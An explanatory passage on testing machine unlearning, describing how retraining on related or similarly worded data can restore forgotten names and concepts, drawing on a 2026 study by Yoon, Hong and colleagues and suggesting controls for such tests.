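That conclusion needs a control, because the retraining may teach the concept again. One of their two tests trains on pictures of the target itself, with a technique normally used to teach image generators new subjects. The other, going by its printed formula, trains the edited model to match predictions from the original weights, which still hold the concept. A suitable control would give the same training to a model that never had the concept. If the edited model learned the concept much faster, it had probably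 kept some knowledge of it.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, took language models that had unlearned facts about ten invented authors and retrained them on harmless data that didn't include the forgotten questions. They then tested whether the models could again give the authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions.

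With all three unlearning methods, the questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more effectively than the questions about the same authors. In one case, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though some of those questions contained the missing names. The form of the sentences evidently mattered more than their subject. When the researchers rewrote the forget set in varied forms before unlearning, the names were much harder to restore.

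This contradicts an earlier benchmark, in which retraining on closely related topics restored the most. Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the retraining sets. Larger sets led to more training steps, and the benchmark tested the models only at the end. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and counted the best result at any step, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For one of the forgotten subjects, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text on the subject itself. A developer who tests a removal by retraining only on related material could wrongly conclude that it is permanent.

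Retraining could also test for members that the retraining data never mentions. After removing a harmless category such as vehicles, a developer could retrain the model on cars and check whether its knowledge of bicycles returns. Yoon and colleagues cite a similar earlier result, in which a model that had unlearned exam questions about business recovered them after training on other subjects, such as chemistry. If knowledge of bicycles returned, the model had probably kept it. Other training might still restore that knowledge even if training on cars did not. Retraining another copy on sentences of the same form about furniture would show whether the knowledge returned because cars are also vehicles or only because of the wording.
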